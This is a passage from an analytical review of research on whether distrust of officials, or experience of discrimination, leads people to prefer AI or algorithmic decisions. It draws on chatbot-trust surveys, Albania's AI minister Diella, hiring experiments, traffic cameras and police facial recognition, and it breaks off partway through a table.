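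Support for AI was higher among people who had heard that the other party's president appointed Powell. Some people don't take in or believe such information, so the researchers also estimated its effect on those it convinced that Powell was the other party's appointee. Among them, it raised support for AI by over 45%.

Because people were randomly assigned to what they heard, the result can't be due to one group being younger or fonder of technology. This is the best evidence so far that suspicion of the human in charge can by itself make people more favourable to a machine. But it doesn't show that they end up preferring the machine. If 20 people in 100 had supported AI to begin with (an invented number), a rise of 45% would bring that to 29, and 71 would still not support it. People may also accept AI more readily for setting interest rates than for most decisions, because rates are numbers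 and nobody expects the Federal Reserve to hear their side before setting one.

*Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* (Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina, 2025) suggests another explanation for such results, that people may want AI where it might disrupt a policy they dislike. Liberals in the research were more accepting of AI in policy-making when the existing policy leaned conservative, and conservatives were more accepting when it leaned liberal. The effect did not appear to extend to other kinds of policy adviser.

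In the experiments by Cornil and colleagues, each side also found AI more impartial when it threatened the other side's policy. This complicates Molina and Sundar's account of the machine heuristic, in which distrust leads people to see machines as objective and therefore to trust them. The belief in objectivity may partly be a justification for a preference people already had. If so, support of this kind won't last. A partisan who wants AI to replace the other side's officials today may want human officials back if their own side wins the next election.

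### Do people who distrust officials trust chatbots?

The most striking figures on this subject are about modern chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys that each cover about 1,000 people in some 70 countries. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* repeats the figure. This would be strong evidence for substitution if 58% of people had compared the two and put the chatbot first.

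The Council on Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of respondents in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their interests, and 28% trusted elected officials. This probably doesn't mean that respondents said they trusted chatbots more than officials, because the figures come from two separate questions. The Council's title describes the figures correctly, but the wording in CIP's index presents the difference between the two totals as a comparison that each person made.

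The other figures in circulation come from different questions and rounds. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives the pooled results, and CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* gives the dates.

| Figure | What respondents said | Round |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | They trust their AI chatbot to act in their best interests | 4 (May 2025) |
| 28% | They trust elected officials | 4 (May 2025) |
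| 50% | They trust their AI chatbot to act in their best interests | 3, 4 and 6 pooled (March to August 2025) |
| 38% | AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives | 3, 4 and 6 pooled (March to August 2025) |
| 36.6% | The same statement about better decisions | 9 (2026) |
| 3.7% | They would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf | 9 (2026) |

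We can't tell from the totals of 58% and 28% whether the people who distrust officials are the ones who trust AI. In a group of 100 respondents, 58 would trust their chatbot and 28 would trust officials. If all 28 also trusted their chatbot, so would 30 of the 72 who don't trust officials. That would be a strong form of spillover, with 100% of the people who trust officials trusting their chatbot, compared with 42% of those who don't. If none of the 28 trusted their chatbot, 58 of the other 72 would, or 81%, which would strongly support the distrust hypothesis. If the two kinds of trust were unrelated, 58% of both groups would trust their chatbot, and about 42 of the 100 respondents would still trust their chatbot but not officials.

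CIP's summaries report the totals without this breakdown, but anyone could calculate it from CIP's published data for the rounds that included both questions.

The two questions also concern different things. A person chooses to use a chatbot, which answers her politely and can't tax or fine her, while elected officials have power over her whether or not she voted for them. Her answer about the chatbot might change if it had similar power.

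The question about better decisions is closer to a real comparison, and the share favouring AI falls to between 37% and 38%. When CIP asked in 2026 how people would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them and only 8.4% wanted another human to. About half (49.7%) wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

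This suggests that many people who think poorly of their representatives want more power for themselves rather than a different ruler. In the same round, 48.7% said one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything.

One of CIP's results is evidence against spillover. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 56.6% of respondents trust AI chatbots but only 34.6% trust AI companies. Many people evidently separate a machine from the organisation behind it, at least when they use the machine every day and the organisation is a distant firm. Different wording may explain some of the gap, since CIP asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests but whether companies do what is right.

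All these figures come from people who are unusually likely to be comfortable with AI. CIP recruits through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and 67% of participants in the 2026 round were under 35. CIP describes the results as a structured dialogue rather than a representative poll.

### Albania's AI minister

The distrust hypothesis predicts that people who distrust their government will welcome a machine that takes over some of its decisions, and in September 2025 the Albanian government offered its citizens almost exactly that. Edi Rama, the prime minister, announced that an AI system called Diella would oversee public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys roads, hospitals and everything else. Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns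 to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

Albanians had plenty of reason to distrust their officials. Several former ministers were in prison or on trial, the mayor of Tirana was in jail on corruption charges, and a former deputy prime minister had fled the country. Procurement was among the areas most prone to scandal. If distrust of officials is enough to make people welcome a machine, Albanians should have been among the most likely to welcome one.

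Diella had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped people get documents from e-Albania, the government's online services site. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes its debut as a minister on 18 September. An avatar in traditional dress appeared on two large screens and gave a three-minute speech. Its claim to have "no personal ambition or interests" expresses the positive machine heuristic. Opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker of parliament ended the session after 25 minutes. They believed that the government would use the program to hide corruption, though they didn't explain how.

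Legally, Diella is less of a minister than the announcement implied. The president's decree names Rama as prime minister and, in its third article, makes him directly responsible for Diella. Diella was supposed to take tenders out of politicians' hands, but the country's most powerful politician is responsible for it. Its practical powers are also vague. Almost a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Rama expected it eventually to help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but that the government had not fully explained how. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit.

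The same article describes an investigation of the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The suspect tenders do not include the contract for Diella. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director, along with two owners of technology companies, and have obtained orders to seize more than €40 million in assets. By mid-August 2026 they had not indicted any of the accused, and the investigation was continuing.

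Even if nobody has tampered with Diella, a machine that can't take a bribe still depends on people who can, because they decide what data it receives and whether anyone acts on its output. Some Albanians made this point as soon as Rama announced Diella's promotion. Tirana Times quoted one Facebook user who predicted that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania, and another who expected the stealing to continue with Diella taking the blame. These comments are clear examples of spillover, but two Facebook users can't show how common the view was. Opposition politicians also had their own reasons to reject anything Rama proposed. The Albanian case shows that the promise of an incorruptible machine can fail to convince people who distrust the government, but it doesn't show how many people the promise did convince.

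### Does using AI change trust in the institution?

An institution's use of AI can also affect how much people trust it. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested this with 18,758 survey responses from July 2020 to April 2021. Some respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of institutions such as American hospitals to do what is best for society. Others answered the same question about, for example, hospitals "that use Artificial Intelligence systems".

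| Institution | AI not mentioned | Uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.19 |

Mentioning AI reduced trust in three of the four institutions, and trust in the police fell from just above the scale's midpoint of 4 to just below it. Mentioning mindfulness training barely affected trust in the police, so people were not objecting to just any change. But mentioning training against implicit bias lowered trust in the police by 0.51 points and trust in companies by 0.47, slightly more than AI did. Perhaps some respondents took this training as a sign that the institution had a problem, and they may have seen the use of AI the same way.

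Government agencies were the exception. They were the least trusted of the four institutions without AI, and trust in them rose slightly with it. Collins and Jones call this puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. The whole table partly fits that idea. The gap between the most and least trusted institutions shrank from 1.48 points without AI (4.53 − 3.05) to 0.78 with it (4.02 − 3.24), as if respondents had mixed their opinion of each institution with a single, rather low opinion of AI. Mixing opinions this way would lower trust in a well-regarded institution and raise it in a very poorly regarded one.

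Four institutions are too few to establish such a pattern, and companies, which also started below the midpoint, lost trust. People may also have imagined different machines for each institution, such as facial recognition for the police and a form-processing program for a government agency. The gain for agencies was small and only just statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

Collins and Jones also couldn't compare how AI affected people who already distrusted an institution with how it affected those who trusted it, because each respondent answered only one question. The gain for government agencies might have come from people who distrust officials and were glad to see a machine involved, or equally from people who trust the government and were pleased that it was modernising.

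## Does experience of discrimination turn people toward machines?

Distrust of corrupt officials is a poor reason to prefer a machine they control, but fear of prejudice seems to be a better one. If a driver believes that officers stop her because she is Black, a camera that photographs every car that runs the red light seems to remove the cause of her complaint.

Researchers test this idea by comparing members of disadvantaged groups with everyone else, by asking people whether they have suffered discrimination, or by leading people to expect bias in a particular decision. Group membership, past discrimination and expected bias don't always occur together. A Black driver may never have had a bad encounter with the police, while a White job applicant may have lost offers because of his accent. Almost anyone would expect bias after learning that the official handling their case dislikes people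 from their town. Researchers can randomly assign people to expect bias, but not to have a particular race or personal history, so the best evidence about causes concerns expected bias.

### Expecting bias in the decision at hand

*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three experiments on whether people choose AI because they think it is impartial. In the first, 118 people imagined applying to two companies. At one, an experienced manager would use personal judgment to decide whether to hire them, while at the other, an AI program would decide from large amounts of data. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial (4.2 on a scale from −10 for the human to +10 for the AI), but 77% preferred the manager.

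They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. This may explain the apparent contradiction, since applicants who expect to make a good impression have a reason to avoid an impartial judge. One person who preferred a human complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm", while nearly everyone who chose the AI said it would be less biased.

In the second experiment, 369 people considered decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan. They could choose a human who favoured people with certain demographic characteristics or a program that ignored such characteristics. Some participants learned that they had the favoured characteristics, some learned that they lacked them, and some didn't know.

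In the third study, 318 people imagined being a retail manager looking for a new job. Half imagined working for a large, prestigious store and being respected in their industry. The other half imagined working for a small, insignificant store and having people in the industry look down on them. All the participants then chose whether the new store's manager or an AI would interview them and decide whether to hire them.

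| What participants knew or imagined | Chose the human | Chose the AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about bias | 77% | 23% | −53 |
| Experiment 2: human biased in their favour | 63% | 37% | −26 |
| Experiment 2: human biased, direction unknown | 37% | 63% | +26 |
| Experiment 2: human biased against them | 19% | 81% | +62 |
| Experiment 3: the industry respects them | 81% | 19% | −61 |
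| Experiment 3: the industry looks down on them | 59% | 41% | −17 |

In the second experiment, people clearly substituted the AI for the human decision maker. Self-interest explains much of this, since most people kept the human who was biased in their favour. But 63% chose the AI when the bias could have helped or hurt them, so many people must have valued impartiality for its own sake or disliked the risk.

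The description of the program in that experiment guaranteed that it had no demographic preferences and worked without human input, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe it was impartial. Nobody can give the driver such a guarantee about the camera, which someone may have put in her neighbourhood on purpose.

In the third experiment, participants read that people in the industry looked down on them, but not that this manager did or that the AI would be impartial. The share choosing the AI doubled, but most people still chose the manager, so expected bias didn't even produce levelling. Expected bias may not explain the whole increase. Those who imagined working at the insignificant store were also more likely to feel that other candidates were better qualified, and some may have picked the AI because they doubted they could impress anyone in person.

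Claudy and colleagues suggest that people who face prejudice might support AI more strongly, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that trust in an AI's impartiality may depend on trust in whoever calibrates it, in which case distrust of those people would likely extend to the AI.

People's beliefs about society in general may also affect whether they expect bias. Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, reports seven experiments with 961 participants in total, in settings including healthcare and recruitment. Attributing inequality to external factors, rather than to the people who are worse off, increased people's preference for algorithmic decisions. People can hold this belief without having experienced discrimination themselves. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* makes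 a similar claim about medicine. Wu's experiments were small, averaging about 137 people each, and the increase may not amount to substitution.

### When human bias doesn't change the choice

Even when a human might be biased, people can choose a machine for other reasons. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, found that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for dividing money, but that concern about bias didn't drive the preference.

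An earlier version of the paper, Chugunova and Luhan (2022), describes the experiment in detail. Participants, mostly in their twenties, earned tokens worth real money through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent respectively. A third party, either a human or an algorithm, could then redistribute the tokens between two participants. Each participant chose which they wanted, and a random draw decided if they disagreed.

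To make bias possible, the researchers used a standard method from social psychology. Everyone chose their favourite of two paintings, one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky. Even a shared preference this trivial can lead people to favour their own group. In one version of the experiment, everyone involved knew each other's choices, while in another nobody did, so the human decision maker had no basis for favouritism.

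| Situation | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Paintings secret, so no favouritism possible | 63.3% |
| Paintings known, human might favour the participant | 63.4% |
| Paintings known, no reason to expect favouritism | 63.5% |
| Paintings known, human might favour the other person | 64.6% |

In Chugunova and Luhan's study, 64.6% of people chose the algorithm when the human could discriminate against them, and almost as many chose it when the human couldn't. If the study had included only people at risk of bias, the 64.6% would have looked like good evidence that fear of discrimination makes people choose machines. In the regression from the start of this report, b1 was positive and b3 was about zero.

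The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from fear of real prejudice, because a preference for Klee is a very weak basis for prejudice. The human also received a fixed fee and had nothing to gain by discriminating. The description of the algorithm was unusually attractive. Participants read that it would apply patterns from a survey in which several hundred people had decided what a fair distribution was. They may have chosen it because they preferred the views of hundreds of people to those of one stranger, not because they preferred a machine to a human.

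Participants later judged the algorithm's decisions to be as fair as the human's but were slightly less satisfied with them. One reason may be that the algorithm decided partly at random. If one person had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, it left the tokens as they were about 76% of the time and split them about 22% of the time. Its decisions were therefore more likely than the human's to follow no consistent principle, which participants strongly disliked.

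People can also notice human bias and still trust the human more. Demirdag (2022) calls this "bias tolerance" in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, which reports four experiments with 3,121 participants. In the first, 640 people imagined that either a human team or an algorithm had decided on their bank loan or annual bonus. They rated the humans as more biased but more trustworthy.

In the third experiment, 1,280 people read that a bank agent or an algorithm had approved or rejected their loan application. Some read that the decision was unfair, for example that the bank had rejected them even though they were better able to repay than other applicants. Participants again rated the human as more biased on average but trusted the human more. Demirdag reports bias tolerance even for unfair rejections.

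"Tolerance" is a slightly misleading name, because participants who saw more bias in a decision trusted it less. But participants also saw the human as more emotional, and those who saw more emotion were more satisfied. Demirdag estimates that in the third experiment, seeming emotional raised satisfaction with the human three times as much as seeming biased lowered it. The estimate relies on answers from the same short questionnaire. The experiment did not randomly vary how emotional the human seemed, so participants who already liked the human may have rated everything about them more favorably.

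These results seem to contradict the second experiment by Claudy and colleagues, in which 81% avoided a biased human, but the alternatives differed. Claudy's participants could choose a machine that they knew to be impartial. In Demirdag's loan experiment, people who read about an unfair algorithm had no reason to think it any fairer than an unfair bank agent. Human bias makes people choose a machine only if they expect the machine to be fairer.

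The word "bias" may also have meant different things. In one of Demirdag's experiments, participants imagined that a person or an algorithm had picked a purchase for them, such as a holiday or a piece of jewellery. Calling a person biased about holidays may mean only that she has preferences. People who have never suffered from official prejudice can also more easily tolerate it, since it may even work in their favour. Demirdag recommends testing marginalised groups, such as Asian Americans applying to college, who might react differently to racial bias.

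### Having suffered discrimination

Talebi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling coping mechanisms in marketplace discrimination*, studied how customers respond after other people discriminate against them. In three laboratory studies and a field study of customers' real choices, those who had faced discrimination relied more on recommendations from AI than on those from humans. Talebi and colleagues describe this as algorithm appreciation, which would make it substitution, though only for advice that customers could ignore.

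However, the reason seems to have been embarrassment rather than a belief that AI is fairer, because the effect weakened when people would use the product in private. If customers had turned to AI because they thought it was impartial, privacy shouldn't have mattered. Similarly, a driver whom an officer once humiliated in front of her children might welcome a traffic camera because it can't humiliate her, even if she thinks its fines are just as unfair. She might have no such reason to prefer a machine for decisions that officials make out of public view.

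Surveys of people who have suffered discrimination don't show the same enthusiasm for AI. The World Risk Poll asked people around the world whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The poll's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* reports that in 16 countries, people who had experienced discrimination because of their race or nationality, skin colour or gender were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to answer "mostly harm". The 16 include South Africa, Israel, Turkey, Mexico and Vietnam, as well as three Scandinavian countries where people are generally among the most positive about AI.

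| Country | "Mostly harm", no discrimination | "Mostly harm", experienced discrimination | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 14% | 26% | +12 |
| Denmark | 15% | 26% | +11 |
| Sweden | 11% | 21% | +10 |

Even in these countries, only about a quarter of the people who had experienced discrimination expected AI to be mostly harmful. Worldwide, the difference almost disappears. Of those who had experienced discrimination, 35% expected harm and 35% expected help, compared with 32% and 33% of those who hadn't. Among people who chose help or harm, 50% of the first group and 49% of the second expected harm. The main global difference was that people who had experienced discrimination were more likely to have an opinion.

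The list of 16 countries therefore gives a one-sided impression. A survey of many countries will always include some with large differences, partly by chance, especially where few people report discrimination. Since the worldwide difference is so small, the difference in many other countries must be small or reversed.

People also weren't asked to compare AI with humans. Someone could expect AI to do harm by destroying jobs and still prefer it to a prejudiced official. The figures don't show that discrimination caused the pessimism, either.

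Another result from the World Risk Poll fits spillover better. Among internet users, 42% of those who had not experienced discrimination were very worried about the theft of their personal information online, compared with 46% of those who had experienced one form of discrimination and 54% of those who had experienced two or more. People who had experienced more forms were also more likely to worry that governments, criminals or companies would misuse their data. These worries seem to be about the people behind the technology, and an automated decision usually requires giving those people more data.

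Talebi and colleagues studied people soon after an incident, when they wanted to avoid a repetition, while the World Risk Poll covered experiences from any point in a person's life. A bad encounter might make someone want to deal with a machine soon afterward without making them optimistic about machines making more decisions in the future.

### An official from one's own group

People who expect prejudice from officials could also want different officials. Political scientists who study "representative bureaucracy" argue that citizens trust an agency more when its staff share their background, even if the agency's policies don't change. Gaozhao and Wright cite research in which Black citizens rated a police department better overall when it had more Black officers, even if it also performed worse and had more misconduct complaints.

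Their own conjoint experiment let people choose between this remedy and automation. In October 2020, 970 Americans imagined that welfare applications needed checking for eligibility and completeness. Each participant chose one reviewer from each of three pairs. A reviewer could be an algorithm or a government official. The officials varied in race, gender and training, which ranged from less than one year to six years. The algorithms' training also varied.

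Participants as a whole were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm. The gap was 17 points among Black participants and 12 among White participants, so belonging to a group with a history of discrimination didn't make people favour the algorithm.

Black participants were 11 points more likely to choose a Black official than a White one, and 15 points more likely to choose a Black official than a Hispanic one. White participants showed no such preference for their own race. Gaozhao and Wright had predicted that minority participants would prefer the algorithm to an official from another group, so they separately analyzed the choices Black participants and women made between an official and an algorithm. The table adds approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

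| Participants | Official compared with an algorithm | Official's advantage (points) | 95% interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black official | +30 | +2 to +58 | 56 |
| Black | Official of another race | +11 | −10 to +31 | 84 |
| Women | Female official | +16 | −3 to +35 | 128 |
| Women | Male official | +12 | −10 to +34 | 126 |

Black participants preferred a Black official to the algorithm but had no clear preference between the algorithm and officials of other races. This doesn't establish that they liked the two equally, because the interval is far too wide. It runs from a 31-point preference for the officials to a 10-point preference for the algorithm, and the best single estimate still favours the officials.

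These pairs alone also cannot establish that the official's race changed how Black participants felt about the algorithm. The two advantages differ by about 20 points, with a standard error of roughly 18, so the difference could easily be chance. The comparisons between officials used far more data and are better evidence that race mattered. For women, the official's gender made little difference when the alternative was an algorithm.

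Including a Black official among the options helps separate attitudes toward machines from attitudes toward the officials they would replace. Suppose a survey without that option found that Black residents were evenly split between a traffic camera and "a police officer". If they pictured a White officer, their answers might reflect who works for the police more than how they feel about machines, and a council might win more of their trust by recruiting Black officers than by installing cameras. Gaozhao and Wright suggest, though, that automation could help where an agency can't recruit enough minority staff.

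They also asked participants how they expected reviewers to perform, and the answers complicate the idea that people see machines as fairer. Participants didn't expect the algorithm to apply rules more consistently than officials, and the odds that they thought a reviewer likely to "apply equity" were 38% higher when the reviewer was an official rather than an algorithm. But participants in the first experiment by Claudy and colleagues thought AI was more impartial. The two results may be compatible, because treating everyone by the same rule is impartial but may not be equitable. For example, a welfare applicant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital would want a reviewer who could take her reason into account.

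The stakes were deliberately low, since the reviewers only checked the quality of applications. Gaozhao and Wright contrast their result with Miller and Keiser's experiment on traffic tickets, in which Black participants, unlike White ones, were more likely to rate automation above police officers. A Black American may have much more reason to fear a police officer at a traffic stop than a welfare reviewer.

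### When the machine discriminates

A machine can attract people who want impartial decisions only as long as they believe it is impartial, and that belief is often wrong. An algorithm that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them. Demirdag gives the example of Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm because it had learned to prefer men from hiring patterns in a male-dominated industry.

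Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when they know that an algorithm discriminates, in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*. A random half of the 716 American participants first read about the long history of discrimination against Black applicants in American hiring. All participants then read about a company whose algorithm gave Black job applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White applicants. Some also read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, and others read both this and that it would perpetuate any bias in those decisions.

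Participants generally rated the algorithm unfair and untrustworthy. On scales from −3 to 3, its average ratings were between −1.3 and −1.4 for three kinds of fairness and −1.4 for trust. Explaining where its bias came from made almost no difference, perhaps because all participants already knew that it had discriminated. An explanation might have a larger effect on people who assume that an algorithm is neutral.

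After reading the history of discrimination, white participants became more negative about the algorithm, while participants from racial minorities became more positive, although the algorithm discriminated against Black applicants. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may make algorithms look more objective by comparison. If so, distrust of humans can raise people's opinion of a machine even when they know it is biased.

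This would be striking evidence for the distrust hypothesis, but participants didn't rate a human recruiter, so the experiment can't show whether minority participants came to prefer the algorithm. Only 127 of the 344 minority participants identified as Black, and almost as many identified as Asian, so many of those who became more positive were not in the group the algorithm harmed. Lima and colleagues did find similar results when they divided participants into narrower racial categories.

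Lima's participants who believed more strongly that racial injustice exists also judged the algorithm more unfair and trusted it less. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's finding that blaming inequality on external causes makes people favour algorithms. The most likely explanation is that Lima's participants knew their algorithm was biased. Someone who thinks that society treats some groups unfairly may favour an algorithm as a way to avoid that unfairness, but not once she learns that the algorithm is unfair too.

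People's reactions may also depend on how the machine discriminates. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial‐Abi and Giannetti (2026) ran four experiments and analysed existing data. They found that members of legally protected groups, such as racial minorities, reacted more negatively to a discriminatory algorithm when it seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. This was true both when the algorithm had learned from unrepresentative data and when it used a proxy such as a postcode, which seems neutral but can stand in for race.

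These reactions suggest why a preference for machines could be fragile among people with the most reason to distrust human judges. *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes more generally that people's appreciation of algorithms can easily turn into aversion. Job applicants may see a formula that ranks them by number as incapable of prejudice, but a chatbot that interviews them and then describes their "background" and "cultural fit" in fluent English could remind them of recruiters who turned them down.

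## Do people who distrust the police prefer automated policing?

Police use machines in at least two ways. Some, such as red-light cameras, replace an officer's judgement. Others give officers powers they didn't have before. Facial recognition compares people's faces with police photographs, and predictive policing forecasts where crime is likely so that a force can send officers there. A driver who distrusts the police has good reason to welcome the cameras but to fear the other two technologies.

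Most of the evidence fits that guess, but the camera studies and the facial recognition studies are hard to compare because they asked such different questions.

### Cameras in place of officers

Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether people's opinion of a red-light camera depends on the race of the officers it would replace. Université Laval's summary of the study, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, describes the design. In December 2019, 116 Black and 278 White Americans read a mock news story about a local government choosing between an officer and a camera. Some saw a photograph of two Black officers with the story, and others saw two White officers. Participants then rated the officer and the camera on five-point scales, and the researchers recorded whether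 each person rated the camera higher.

The photograph made a significant difference to Black participants but not to White participants. The table adds approximate 95% confidence intervals, which assume that half of the Black participants (58 people) saw each photograph.

| Black participants who ... | Saw Black officers | Saw White officers | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
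| preferred the camera | 43% | 59% | +16 | −2 to +34 |
| rated the camera higher on fairness and personal preference | 45% | 69% | +24 | +7 to +41 |
| put the likelihood of a search among their top two factors in judging fairness | 16% | 36% | +20 | +4 to +36 |

When the officers were White, most Black participants favoured the camera, which is substitution. Chance is unlikely to explain the 69%, but it could explain the 59%. When the officers were Black, opinion was almost evenly divided. Université Laval calls the 16-point difference statistically significant, but with groups this small it would be significant only in a one-sided test.

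The answers about searches help explain why the officers' race mattered, since a camera can't search anyone. In *警察改革 (Police Reform)*, a plain-language account of the experiment, Keiser and Miller argue that avoiding physical contact with the police is an important part of the camera's appeal. Black drivers have reason to fear searches, since in one study cited in *Speeding into the Future*, a law journal article, they were 115% more likely than White drivers to be searched during a traffic stop. But even among Black participants who saw White officers, 64% didn't put searches among their top two factors. The photograph also changed their views on how the law would be applied and whether drivers would get the result they deserved, so impartiality probably mattered too.

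*Does Black and Blue Matter?* (Alston and Owens, 2023) helps separate the fear of an unfair ticket from the fear of the stop itself. Participants imagined driving through a real but unnamed American city with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They earned more money by driving faster but paid a fixed fine if they got a ticket. The chance of a ticket depended partly on the city's real ticketing records. Black participants expected a higher chance of a ticket than White participants at all but the fastest speeds. Neither group's expectations changed consistently with the racial make-up of the police force.

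In a follow-up survey, however, Black respondents expected Black officers to treat Black drivers better than White officers would. So the officers' race seems to affect how people expect to be treated during a stop more than whether they expect a ticket. If so, Miller and Keiser's participants may have liked the camera mainly because it would let them avoid being stopped.

What people expect from officers doesn't always affect what they do, though. Black participants in Alston and Owens's study were willing to pay 167% more than White participants to learn the racial make-up of a police force, but they drove at about 46 miles per hour regardless of the make-up. Similarly, a driver could expect worse treatment from White officers but not bother to vote for a camera.

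Miller and Keiser's experiment also varied the officers' race rather than people's distrust, so it can't show whether the Black participants who most distrusted the police were the ones who favoured the camera. The experiment took place before a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, and the camera may have become more attractive since then. In a Gallup poll after the murder, which Alston and Owens cite, 56% of White Americans but only 18% of Black Americans felt very confident that their local police would treat them with respect.

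Reminding people of police bias can also increase support for cameras. In a survey experiment in *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement*, presenting cameras as a way to reduce racial bias multiplied the odds of support by 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.18). If half the public would otherwise support cameras, that would raise support to about 65% (range 53% to 76%). But people can support cameras without preferring them to officers.

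### Who decides where the camera goes

Traffic cameras still leave some decisions to people, who choose the intersection, the speed that triggers a ticket and the size of the fine. A driver who distrusts the police but trusts the city government might not mind this, while one who distrusts both may suspect that the city is using the cameras to raise money.

Traffic cameras that treat every car alike can still burden some neighbourhoods more than others, as they did in Chicago. ProPublica's *Chicago’s “Race-Neutral” Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* reports that the city had cameras at close to 300 locations, spread roughly evenly among Black, Latino and White neighbourhoods. But residents of majority-Black ZIP codes, who made up 27% of the population, received 38% of speed-camera tickets, according to Streetsblog NYC. That is about 1.7 times as many tickets per resident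 as in the rest of the city ((38 ÷ 27) ÷ (62 ÷ 73)).

The race of the people ticketed is unknown, and the figures don't show that anyone meant to target Black drivers. The design of the streets may explain part of the difference, since people drive faster on wide, open roads. But the city also lowered the speed at which drivers get a ticket, which expanded enforcement without new cameras. Researchers who studied the programme recommended scaling fines to people's ability to pay.

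Gipson Rankin, Moses and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Stategraft*, argue that cameras take money from vulnerable people under the guise of law enforcement. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of *Speeding into the Future*, 18 American states and 36 cities ban red-light and speed cameras, and the growing backlash involves similar complaints about revenue and excessive fines. People who object for these reasons distrust the government that profits from the cameras, which is a form of spillover, even if they have no complaint about the police.

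### Machines that give the police more power

People who distrust the police are less supportive of facial recognition. *Live facial recognition* (Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues, 2020) analysed a survey of Londoners about cameras that check the faces of passers-by in real time. People who trusted the police, and especially those who thought police power was legitimate, were more likely to accept the technology. Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford (2020) report that worry about privacy was the main reason for opposition, but that confidence in the police seemed to ease that worry. People's opinion of the police also predicted their support much better than their concern about crime did.

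*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) found the same pattern in a far larger survey. The UK Home Office commissioned the survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. Overall, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it.

| Trust in the police | People | Support police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
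| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

Support was 51 points lower among people with no trust in the police than among those with complete trust. Even so, only 39% of the least trusting group opposed the technology, and another 31% were neutral or unsure.

These figures look like spillover, but neither this survey nor Pickering and colleagues' included a question about the human alternative. People with no trust in the police might still prefer the software to officers who look for suspects without it.

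Age and politics may also explain part of the difference. In the Home Office survey, people aged 55 and over were more likely to support facial recognition, and those under 35 were more likely to oppose it. The Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026), a survey of Londoners, reports that trust in the Metropolitan Police depends far more on politics than on ethnicity. Green voters were the only group that distrusted the force on balance. They and people under 25 were also more sceptical of police power in general. Politics may therefore explain both their distrust and their opposition.

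### The same machine in different hands

Researchers can avoid this problem by varying who runs the machine. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues did this with 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each participant read about an AI tool that either the local sheriff's office or the FBI was considering. The tool would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for signs of misconduct by officers. All participants also read that such systems might make errors and violate privacy.

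On a five-point scale, people trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly 0.27 points more than they trusted the FBI. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff very slightly less. Each person was randomly assigned to read about one of the agencies, so this is good evidence that people judge a police tool partly by who controls it. But the agency had little effect on whether people wanted the tool. Average support was 2.84 for the sheriff's tool and 2.76 for the FBI's, both leaning slightly toward opposition.

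Other results from the same experiment are harder to reconcile with spillover. Democrats rated their warmth toward the police about 16 points lower than Republicans did on a 100-point scale, but they supported police AI more.

| Tool | Support among strong Democrats | Support among strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | 2.99 | 2.70 |
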